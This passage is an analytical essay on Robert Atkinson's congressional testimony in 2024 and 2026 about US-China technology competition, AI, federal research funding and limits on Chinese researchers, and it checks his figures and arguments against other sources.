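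Supporters of cooperation on narcotics want China to restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl, which would presumably take some bargaining. Atkinson complained that China offers help on climate in return for looser export controls. That is a reason to refuse a bad deal, but it doesn't justify ruling out every deal.

### The ten-industry study

Atkinson's evidence that China might win came from a 20-month ITIF study of whether Chinese companies can innovate or only copy, published the week before the hearing. As he explained in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024), there are no good data on companies' innovations apart from drug approvals, so ITIF combined three methods. It compared national figures, such as numbers of researchers and scientific articles. It also picked 44 companies at random from the 679 Chinese firms on a European list of the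 world's 2,500 largest research spenders, and scored each from 1, a pure copier, to 10, ahead of the global leading edge. The average was 6, or perhaps two years behind the leading edge. Zhipu, an AI company, scored 8. Finally, ITIF studied ten industries through published literature and conversations with experts, which Atkinson considered the most important of the three methods.

ITIF judged China to be ahead in nuclear power and level with the leaders in electric vehicles and batteries. China was near the leaders in AI, robotics, displays and quantum computing, and behind in chemicals, machine tools, biopharmaceuticals and semiconductors. Its progress was rapid in every field except quantum computing and semiconductors, where it was modest.

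These ratings are expert judgments, and other experts might have scored some industries differently. According to ITIF's *U.S. Study Finds China's Tech Innovation 'Much Stronger' Than Previously Understood* (2024), the analysts looked at each company's research spending, staff, innovation teams, international awards and market share. Several of these measure size as much as originality. Atkinson also went further at the hearing than the study did, saying that Chinese firms were on track to "replace" the Western leaders in most industries, whereas the study found that they would likely "equal or surpass" Western firms in many industries within a decade or so.

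The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which Atkinson testified in 2017, has since supported the general direction of his claims. Its *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) reports that China now leads global innovation in many of the sectors it has targeted.

In ITIF's full report, Atkinson also replied to scholars who doubted that China could innovate. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had called China a "fat tech dragon" because its spending on innovation produced so little, but the scores he relied on ended in 2016. Michael Pettis of Peking University said that no government that set out to build a major innovation center had succeeded. Atkinson named seven that had: Finland, Ireland, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Pettis also expected weak demand at home to hold China back, and Atkinson answered that Chinese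 firms could sell to "the growing global market".

### Whether the market is fixed

That answer fits badly with what he told the House committee a week later, that world markets for advanced goods are "largely fixed, at least in the short-run". He said that if China gains $50 billion in telecom equipment sales, Western firms lose the same amount.

This is true only if total spending on telecom equipment stays the same and Chinese firms' whole gain comes from Western firms. Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on the equipment, $60 billion of it on Chinese products. If Chinese sales rise to $110 billion and the total doesn't change, everyone else's sales fall from $140 billion to $90 billion. But if cheap Chinese equipment lets poorer countries build networks they couldn't otherwise afford, and total spending rises to $230 billion, the others lose only $20 billion. The loss can also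 be more than $50 billion, because if Chinese equipment is 30 percent cheaper, $50 billion of it can replace about $71 billion of Western equipment.

Atkinson's evidence is that ten advanced industries made up 11.9 percent of world output in 1995 and 11.8 percent in 2020. But these industries can grow even if their share stays the same. They produced about $10.1 trillion in 2020, so 3 percent growth would add about $300 billion in a year. China could take $50 billion of that without anyone else selling less. ITIF partly concedes this in the full report, writing that China's gains mean less market share for others and "potentially fewer actual sales".

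Between 2017 and 2020, China's output of computers and electronics rose by $64.7 billion, while South Korea's fell by $18 billion and Japan's by $6.5 billion. Those two losses total $24.5 billion, well under half of China's gain. The report doesn't give a full account of other countries' losses, and 2020 was a pandemic year, so the figures can't establish whether China's gain came at other countries' expense.

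A loss of share can still hurt a company whose sales are steady, because a rival that grows faster can pay for more research. Atkinson's position would have been easier to defend if he had claimed only that. He also accepted that Americans would benefit if China developed a cure for cancer, though Western drug companies would lose market share. This is an important concession for someone who calls the competition a war, because a country at war doesn't usually benefit from its enemy's successes.

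### What he asked for in 2024

Atkinson told the committee that the main problem was a lack of people in the White House with the incentive and ability to organize a response, more than a lack of ideas. For example, the Treasury wants China to keep buying American bonds, and the National Science Foundation hesitates to restrict work with Chinese researchers. He complained that many economists see no difference between potato chips and computer chips as long as GDP grows.

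He first asked Congress for a strategy for advanced industries, which would include:

- a more generous tax credit for research and development;
- a permanent right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year;
- a 25 percent tax credit, for five years, on machinery, buildings and equipment in selected advanced industries;
- more Manufacturing USA centers, which bring companies, universities and government together to develop production technology;
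- a national industrial development bank;
- more use of trade law to keep out unfairly made Chinese products, especially Section 337, which lets the U.S. International Trade Commission block imports.

By July 2026 companies could already deduct equipment immediately. Atkinson didn't give the committee a price for the whole package, though his summary of the study mentions tens of billions of dollars a year. The 25 percent credit alone would cost $2.5 billion for a $10 billion chip plant, even if the company would have built it anyway. In 2019 he had criticized the Small Business Administration's lending for this kind of waste. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Afraid of the PRC* describes ITIF as industry-funded and pro-business. Companies would receive much of the money under the proposals, though ITIF's funding doesn't make the proposals wrong.

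His second request was for a National Competitiveness Council in the White House, staffed by "productionists", people who understand companies, industries and technologies, instead of economists who mainly study markets. The council would compare American industries with China's, assess the Chinese policies that threaten them, choose key sectors and coordinate federal support for each.

It would also lead a China strategy that gave every major agency a role. Customs would seize and destroy illegal Chinese imports. The antitrust agencies would respond to China's use of antitrust law as a weapon, and the export-finance agencies would plan jointly with the states. The National Science Foundation would support American innovation while limiting China's access to the results.

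Many officials would have to change their priorities. Antitrust regulators would put competitiveness before competition, and environmental regulators would give more weight to the effect of their rules on industry. The Small Business Administration would favor firms likely to grow and compete with China. The State Department would put American economic interests first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would do more to keep Chinese firms out of American financial markets.

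Atkinson also wanted the Commerce Department to track state and local programs that favor Chinese companies, including pension fund investments and university partnerships. ITIF estimated that states gave Chinese companies over $2 billion in subsidies between 2010 and 2022. He called for "deep and sustained industry advice" on all this work, and for a program to train officials across the government in Chinese technology policy. Relying on industry advice would make agencies depend on companies to tell them which industries deserved help, and he didn't explain how the council would resist lobbying by the companies it advised and subsidized.

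### The replies at the hearing

Several Republicans favored the same approach. Chairman James Comer asked what one thing agencies should do, and Atkinson said each needed its own plan to counter the Chinese Communist Party. When Clay Higgins raised Chinese involvement in military research at American universities, Atkinson said a university that took Chinese money should lose federal funding. Both answers are in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024).

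Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, spent most of *Opening Statement* (Raskin, 2024) attacking Donald Trump as an admirer of dictators. On China, Comer said the administration had no strategy, and Raskin replied that President Biden had already strengthened alliances and signed laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act, to rebuild strategic industries. Raskin didn't discuss Atkinson's economic argument.

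In *Defending Democracy as a Pillar of U.S. Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) agreed with Atkinson that the competition was intense, but called it "a contest of coalitions", not one between two countries. He thought a strong coalition would let Washington negotiate with Beijing on selected subjects from a position of strength. Atkinson had put allies at the center of his plan in 2017, yet his 2024 recommendations don't mention them. This is a serious gap, because if the United States alone shuts out subsidized Chinese goods, their makers can still grow by selling to other countries.

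Stokes also warned that the country could not protect itself "by becoming more like China", while Atkinson said in ITIF's press release on the study that America should embrace many features of China's science and technology system. They disagreed less than it seems, because Stokes was worried about suspicion of people of Chinese descent and about keeping out foreign talent, and tax credits and development banks would not lead to either. But Atkinson's recommendations left out immigration, which Stokes considered one of America's main advantages over China.

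### April 2026: the roundtable on AI

By early 2026 Atkinson no longer thought the United States could win the economic war with China. In *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, Atkinson (2026) wrote that China was too big and moving too fast, but that America could still avoid losing. By losing, he meant becoming dependent on China for a wide range of key technologies. He now used the term "national power industries" for the industries at stake, which are the internationally traded advanced industries that he thinks military and economic strength depend on.

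On 16 April 2026, Atkinson joined a roundtable on AI and American power held by two House Oversight subcommittees. According to the Office of Rep. Burlison (2026), the subcommittees' chairmen wanted to know how to use AI "to promote American dominance".

Atkinson's main economic claim, in ITIF's summary of his remarks, was that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, GDP would be 22 percent larger by 2045. The arithmetic is right, since an extra 1 percent of growth a year compounds to about 22 percent over 20 years. But it doesn't show that AI will add a point in any year, let alone for 20 years in a row. It also assumes that people work as much as they otherwise would. If AI led them to work 5 percent fewer hours, the gain in GDP would be about 16 percent.

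He added that the extra growth would cut annual deficits by $640 billion. In today's economy of about $30 trillion, a 22 percent gain would be $6.6 trillion, so he was assuming that about a tenth of it would reduce the deficit. That is plausible if Congress doesn't spend the new revenue.

Atkinson worried that Americans would reject AI. He said opposition to new data centers was growing even though all the leading AI developers had promised that their electricity use would not raise consumers' electricity prices. But those promises don't bind others who build data centers, and people also object for other reasons. At the same roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its effect on the climate, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Min.

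He also cited polls in which two-thirds of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs, and 42 percent expected more drawbacks than benefits. In China 88 percent expected more benefits than drawbacks, and Atkinson said, "I firmly believe China is right about that." The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts American pessimists and the other counts Chinese optimists. More importantly, optimism about a technology isn't evidence that it is safe or useful, and people in China may hesitate to criticize something their government promotes.

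### Who is ahead, and what winning would mean

Atkinson gave a mixed picture of the AI race. America produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China produced 30. China led in the number of AI publications, citations and patents granted, but American patents had more impact. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024. He also thought China was ahead in the "AI of Things", which puts AI into physical products.

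The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the best models more directly than these figures do. It reports that every model in a recent Chinese batch, launched around Lunar New Year, came within a few percent of the leading American models of the time, at about a tenth of the price. That fits ITIF's 2024 rating of China as near the leaders and progressing rapidly.

Atkinson told the members that if China won the race, it would gain economic leverage over the United States, and the Chinese military would likely have better weapons. He didn't say what would count as winning. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. The Asia Society argues that because good models are so cheap, the advantage goes to whichever country uses them best. This supports Atkinson's concern about adoption, but it weakens the idea of a race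 that one side wins for good.

A short lead could still matter. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a country with a 3.6-month lead would have models that could handle tasks twice as long as its rival's models could. That might be decisive in a cyberattack, but it would matter less for weapons that take years to build and deploy.

Atkinson's rejection of cooperation is also more harmful in AI than in the cases he discussed in 2024, which did not include AI. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published in September 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a slowdown need not give China the lead, provided that Washington seriously seeks Chinese restraint in return. Any such agreement would have to be verifiable, because neither government would trust the other's word. But someone who believes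 China wants the total defeat of the United States has little reason to look for an agreement, and would have to keep racing however dangerous the technology became.

Atkinson doesn't think that leading in AI would be enough. On 20 November 2026 he published a commentary, listed by ITIF, arguing that the United States must also focus on other advanced industries and emerging technologies. He had made the same point to the House in 2024, saying the country "cannot win wars with data and molecules". The economists Simon Johnson and Elisabeth Reynolds made a similar case in Bloomberg's *How the US Could 'Win AI' But Lose the Tech Race* in June 2026, calling for research on critical minerals, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing and drones. ITIF's output figures support this argument. In 2020 America's lead was largest in information technology and services, but that category accounted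 for only about 19 percent of the output of the ten advanced industries. China was the largest producer in seven of the other nine.

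## July 2026: a plan to redirect federal research toward competition with China

In testimony on 21 July 2026, three months after the AI roundtable, Atkinson asked the Senate Commerce subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness to change the purpose of federal research funding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists three other witnesses: Walter Copan, a former director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford's Hoover Institution; and Julia Phillips, a former member of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF).

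In his written testimony, Atkinson (2026) asked Congress to abandon "the dominant paradigm of investigator-led basic research". He thought it had suited the United States when the country had no serious rival in science or manufacturing, but that the country now had one.

### Vannevar Bush's system

Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, while applied research seeks a practical use. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the war, proposed in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that the federal government pay for basic research and let scientists choose their own subjects. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted an agency to pursue goals the government set. Bush's view prevailed when Congress created NSF in 1950.

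Atkinson attributes five principles to Bush: generous federal funding, awards on merit alone, no conditions attached, equal treatment of all disciplines, and a free international flow of results. Companies were then supposed to turn the discoveries into products, "through some unexplained process". He acknowledges that the system never fully followed these principles. Washington favored physics, engineering and computer science during the Cold War, and it paid for later-stage development in defense, space, health, agriculture and energy. National competitiveness was never one of those missions, but since Washington already funded research for the others, adding it would be a smaller break with the past than the "new model" he announces.

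Atkinson's main argument for applied research is that a larger share of its benefits stays at home. Scientists publish basic research, so foreign companies can use it as easily as American ones, and he cites studies finding that most of the benefits go abroad. He argues that a country that wants to maximize its own welfare should therefore do more applied research and rely on others for basic research. He says most countries already do this at America's expense. The United States ranks 34th of 36 countries in the share of government research money that goes to industrial production and technology.

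To show that applied research benefits the United States more than basic research, Atkinson needs the total benefits of each as well as the share the country keeps, and he doesn't supply the totals. Suppose, using invented figures, that $1 billion of basic research eventually yields $5 billion in benefits worldwide, of which the United States keeps 40 percent, or $2 billion. Suppose the same money spent on applied research yields $2 billion, of which the country keeps 80 percent, or $1.6 billion. The country then gains more from the basic research, even though it keeps twice the share of the benefits from the applied research. The real figures could favor Atkinson.

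His account of China as a free rider also conflicts with his own data. He told the senators that most Chinese research is later-stage work that relies on American discoveries. But a few pages earlier he reported that China publishes 59 percent more articles in leading science journals than the United States does. If that's right, American companies can now learn a good deal from Chinese basic research too.

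Endy (2026), in *Measures for Victory*, proposed the opposite shift, moving about 10 percent of application-focused biotechnology funding to foundational science, tools and better laboratory methods. He argued that a country that loses the race to develop one drug loses only that drug, but a lead in basic tools grows because biologists use each generation of tools to build the next. America led in molecular biology, so it led in gene editing and then in the industry that gene editing made possible. If Endy is right, the country that does the basic research keeps much of the benefit even though everyone can read the papers.

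A senator asked about the balance between the two kinds of research. According to COSSA's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, a report from an association of social science organizations, Endy answered that public money is best spent on foundational work, which often needs long-term funding, while entrepreneurs and industry can pay for applications. This is a difficulty for Atkinson. He favors applied research because its benefits stay close to whoever pays for it, but that also gives companies a reason to pay for it themselves.

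Atkinson replied to people who think private money would replace federal money. He quoted a review by Cockburn and Henderson, who found a convincing case for a high rate of return to public science in the life sciences and no systematic study showing harm. Their findings support more federal research but not moving the money toward applied work, since Atkinson names the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder in that field, as one of the agencies that invest heavily in basic research.

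### How he measured China's progress

Atkinson divided his evidence into inputs to innovation, outputs such as articles and patents, and outcomes such as production and trade. The table shows his main comparisons for inputs and outputs. The spending figures adjust for lower prices in China.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Input: research and development spending, 2024 | $1.03 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
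| Input: business research and development, latest figures | $799 billion | $782 billion |
| Input: full-time equivalent researchers, 2023 | 3 million | 1.7 million |
| Output: articles in leading natural and health science journals, March 2025 to February 2026 | 58,532 | 36,860 |
| Output: universities among the top 25 in the Nature Index | 21 | 3 |
| Output: international patent applications, 2025 | 73,718 | 52,617 |
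| Output: clinical trials listed, 2024 | 7,100 | 6,000 |
| Output: share of the world's highly cited researchers, 2025 | 20 percent | 37 percent |

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it still has far fewer researchers per person. But totals are the right measure for Atkinson's purpose, because an American company competes with all of China's researchers. The United States leads only in the last row, where its share has fallen from 53 percent in 2014 while China's has risen from 4 percent.

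Copan (2026) agreed about the direction in his own testimony, citing an Australian assessment that China leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies. He also cited a less lopsided analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in which the United States keeps the advantage in fields such as biotechnology, AI, advanced chips and jet engines, while China is increasingly competitive in machine tools and robotics and dominant in batteries, rare earths and steel. Atkinson's company data show a similar split. Among the 2,500 firms that spend the most on research, American firms spent 13 percent more than Chinese firms in 2024, after adjusting for the cost of researchers. Excluding drugs and software, Chinese firms spent 6 percent more.

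Outcomes matter most to Atkinson's argument, but he gives the least evidence about them. He says American advanced industries would have to produce $1.5 trillion more to match the share of GDP that advanced industries have in China. He names productivity growth as one of the principal outcome measures but gives no figure for it.

Two of his claims proved inaccurate when checked. Both appear in the corrected testimony on the Senate's website and in ITIF's copy, Atkinson's *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026).

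The first is that China had 3.9 times as much venture capital investment as the United States in 2025 after adjusting for prices, and 1.9 times as much in dollars. His source is a paper by Marius Berger and colleagues, *The OECD Start-ups Database* (2026), which introduces a dataset of nearly 4.5 million start-ups. The claim is almost certainly wrong. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Atkinson uses elsewhere in the testimony, American private investment in AI alone was nearly $286 billion, more than 23 times China's. If even half of that was venture capital, China would have needed over $270 billion of venture capital to reach Atkinson's dollar ratio, when its AI companies attracted about $12 billion of private investment.

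The second is America's trade deficit with China in advanced technology products, which Atkinson puts at $93 billion and, in the next bullet point, at $69 billion. He cites the same ITIF report for both, Long's *The Alarming Performance of US Advanced Technology Product Trade* (2026). In that report, $69 billion is the 2024 figure for China, and $93 billion is the deficit with all the countries that Long didn't list separately. The $69 billion is itself approximate because import and export categories don't match, and Long warns that these are not conventional trade balances. The Economic Policy Institute put the deficit with China at $134.6 billion in 2018, possibly by a different method.

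Long's report raises a larger problem for Atkinson than the mix-up. Between 2014 and 2024, America's trade in these products with the world went from a $29 billion surplus to a $300 billion deficit. The deficit with China grew by $10 billion, about 3 percent of the change. The balance with the European Union worsened by about $71 billion and with Mexico by about $50 billion. Long points out that some Chinese goods may arrive through other countries. Still, much of the decline Atkinson cited was in trade with allies, and he told the senators that it "would not be the end of the world" if allies took over an industry.

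### Where the money would go

Federal support for research and development has fallen from 1.86 percent of GDP at the height of the Cold War to about 0.62 percent, according to Atkinson. In an economy of about $30 trillion, returning to the Cold War level would cost roughly $370 billion more a year. Because money is scarce, he instead suggested tying any new increase to applied research in national power industries.

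He was more definite about engineering, which gets about 15 percent of federal research funding and which he thought should get at least 30 percent. If the total budget stayed the same, the other fields' share would fall from 85 percent to 70, an average cut of about 18 percent. Congress could avoid these cuts by raising the total by about 21 percent and giving engineering the whole increase. Atkinson didn't say which approach he had in mind.

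Atkinson supported the Trump administration's proposal to close NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, on one condition. He said the closure "makes sense as long as the savings are redirected" to engineering, biology, computer science and NSF's technology directorate. Congress may not meet that condition. The House spending bill for 2027 would cut NSF by 20 percent, to $7 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). If NSF closed the directorate to absorb part of that cut, it would have no savings to redirect. Atkinson told the subcommittee that he saw "absolutely no benefit" in the administration's proposed reductions, Legis1 reported.

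Atkinson also wanted NSF to give national competitiveness more weight when it judges the wider effects of proposed research. He cited a 2011 National Science Board review in which 17 percent of proposals and reviewers addressed competitiveness, while 45 percent addressed the participation of women and underrepresented minorities. NSF already does more for industry than his testimony suggests. The Association of American Universities (AAU 2026) points to NSF centers where companies and universities collaborate on applied research in fields such as advanced electronics, manufacturing and biotechnology.

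Atkinson again proposed working with allies, which his 2024 recommendations had left out. He called for joint research in robotics, aerospace and the use of AI, and for a shared network of advanced-industry centers. A country could join if it paid an appropriate share and restricted the flow of knowledge to China much as the United States does.

### Industry funding as a test of research

Budd, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted better measures of scientific success. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Examine U.S. Competition with China*, he suggested in his opening statement that, as Atkinson proposed, industry funding of university research could show which applied research is most valuable. But he did not accept Atkinson's judgment of the system as a whole, and said that Bush's model had served the nation "incredibly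 well".

Atkinson would have federal agencies tie a small part of university funding to how much research money each university raises from business. NSF's engineering research centers would need at least some matching money from industry. Federal laboratories would have to meet enforced targets for getting their discoveries to market. Companies would get a flat 40 percent tax credit for all the research they fund at universities and federal laboratories.

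Under that credit, a company that paid a university $10 million would save $4 million in tax, even if it already planned to fund the research. Atkinson sees it as a benefit that industry would have more say in what universities study. That is reasonable for engineering, but a university could lose public money because companies won't pay for its mathematics or ecology, even if that research is good.

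He told the senators that strong industry funding "pays off economically". As evidence, he cites correlations across the states between industry's share of university research funding and four measures of innovation: 0.14 for high-tech jobs, 0.15 for high-tech start-ups, 0.19 for scientists and engineers, and 0.28 for venture capital. He calls these correlations small, and industry's share accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in venture capital and 2 percent in high-tech jobs. With 50 states, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.28 about one time in 20, and could easily produce the other three. The sources for these figures date from 2016 to 2018.

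The direction of cause is also uncertain. A state with many technology companies has more firms that might sponsor a laboratory, so its industry funding could result from its strong economy. Atkinson's top three states were North Carolina, Georgia and Kansas. Industry partnerships may still be useful, and he also cites a study in which graduate students who worked with industry were more likely to produce patents and other intellectual property. But this is far too little evidence to justify distributing university funding by this measure.

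### Keeping American research from China

The rest of Atkinson's plan would limit what China can learn from American laboratories. He wanted universities to accept that China is "an adversary, not a customer", and he doubted they would do so voluntarily because many depend on Chinese students for tuition and inexpensive research help. He asked Congress and federal agencies for these measures:

- limits on Chinese nationals in postdoctoral jobs at universities and federally funded research centers, which would also have to report the citizenship of their postdocs;
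- a ban on Chinese funding of American research universities, including money that passes through an American organization, with federal research funding as the penalty;
- immediate disclosure of research partnerships with anyone in China, and NSF's permission for work with military-linked institutions;
- federal approval for any research with a Chinese university on technology that has both civilian and military uses.

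He also endorsed two bills. The DETERRENT Act would require universities to report foreign gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more, down from $250,000, and to obtain a waiver for contracts with countries of concern. Atkinson cited Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, which received $17 million and nearly $22 million, respectively, from entities linked to Chinese universities. A House committee found the contracts years after they began. Better disclosure is the easiest of his proposals to defend, because nobody can assess the risk of a partnership without knowing it exists.

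The SAFE Act goes much further. Atkinson says it would deny federal science funding to researchers with a history of collaborating with Chinese-linked entities, and Defense Department funding to universities that partner with adversaries. A ban based on past collaboration could punish scientists for work their own government encouraged at the time. Neither bill had become law when Atkinson testified. If they aren't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

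Atkinson was more moderate on students. He rejected a general ban on Chinese students, arguing that those who stay strengthen American research and weaken China's, and that those turned away would probably study in another advanced country. He wanted universities to screen applicants more carefully and the government to refuse visas to students from Chinese schools with links to theft. He admitted that nobody knows the ratio of "bad apples" to good ones. He also wanted universities to recruit more from India and other countries.

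Atkinson's own best evidence favors admitting Chinese researchers. He cited a Carnegie Endowment study which found that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. Turning all 100 away would have kept 13 people from taking their knowledge home, but the country would have lost the work of the other 87. That policy would be worthwhile only if, on average, each person who left did nearly seven times as much harm as each person who stayed did good. Some of the 87 may yet leave, as Atkinson pointed out, and top AI researchers may be more likely to stay than others because they have unusually good prospects in America. He also cited a survey in which only 43 percent of Chinese students intended to stay, though it measured plans rather than what students later did.

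Atkinson's proposed limits mainly target postdocs who earned their doctorates in China, and he thinks many of them go home. He may be right, but he gave no return rate for them, and NSF doesn't collect data on postdocs' nationality. He asked the government to start tracking where they go. It would make more sense to do that before setting the limits.

Phillips disagreed with him. According to COSSA, she said that chronic underspending on NSF, not foreign PhD students, was a major threat to the country's prosperity and safety. She also warned that American scientists would fall further behind if they lost access to laboratories abroad. Copan described a restriction that had backfired. In 2019 the government limited dealings with listed Chinese companies, including Huawei, which were also helping to write the standards for 5G mobile networks. He called the result "a self-inflicted wound" that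 damaged American companies' position in setting those standards.

Atkinson wanted to limit the 1979 science and technology agreement between the United States and China, rather than cancel it, to subjects that don't help China's national power industries: "Endangered species research sharing, yes. EV research sharing, no." This is a sensible line in principle, and it softens his earlier view that cooperation is a false promise. He is less convincing on health, where he dismissed joint work on influenza on the grounds that China was the source of COVID. If dangerous outbreaks do start there, American scientists have more reason to work with Chinese ones on spotting them early.

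### Budget cuts and political control

By the time of the hearing, many scientists were more worried about the US government than about China's. Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that President Trump had terminated or frozen over $3 billion in grants at NSF and the National Institutes of Health and had fired every member of the National Science Board (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Baldwin Warns Trump Administration Actions Are Damaging U.S. Leadership in Science*). Three weeks earlier, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had told a House hearing that scientists were leaving the country (Magnier 2026, *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*). Copan, who has worked in government and business, wrote that grant cancellations and staff losses had already slowed progress in quantum technology, biotechnology and energy.

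They also objected to a rule on federal grants that the White House budget office had proposed in May. Baldwin said it would let the administration use grants as a political weapon, and Phillips feared that political appointees would replace experts in deciding what NSF funds. Copan agreed that research should move faster and follow national priorities, but thought the rule as drafted would have the opposite effect.

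Atkinson answered that lower funding and the loss of science-based industries to China were the real dangers to science. He argued that science was already political, because the Biden administration had used it to promote diversity goals and scientific journals had moved to the left. He called the current administration's response "perhaps an overreaction" but said scientists had brought it on themselves by failing to police their own conduct. Some of this evidence is poor. To show that *MIT Technology Review* had turned to the "progressive left", he cited an article arguing that nobody can win a US-China AI arms race, a view that people of any party might hold.

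His better reply was that elected representatives are entitled to decide what kinds of science taxpayers support. That is true, and it answers objections to giving engineering a larger share, but Phillips was worried about who picks the individual projects. Congress can double the engineering budget and still leave engineers to judge which proposals are sound. The day after Atkinson testified, House Democrats asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about reports that White House officials were taking part in NSF's proposal reviews. Kratsios denied that the White House decided which proposals got funding, according to COSSA.
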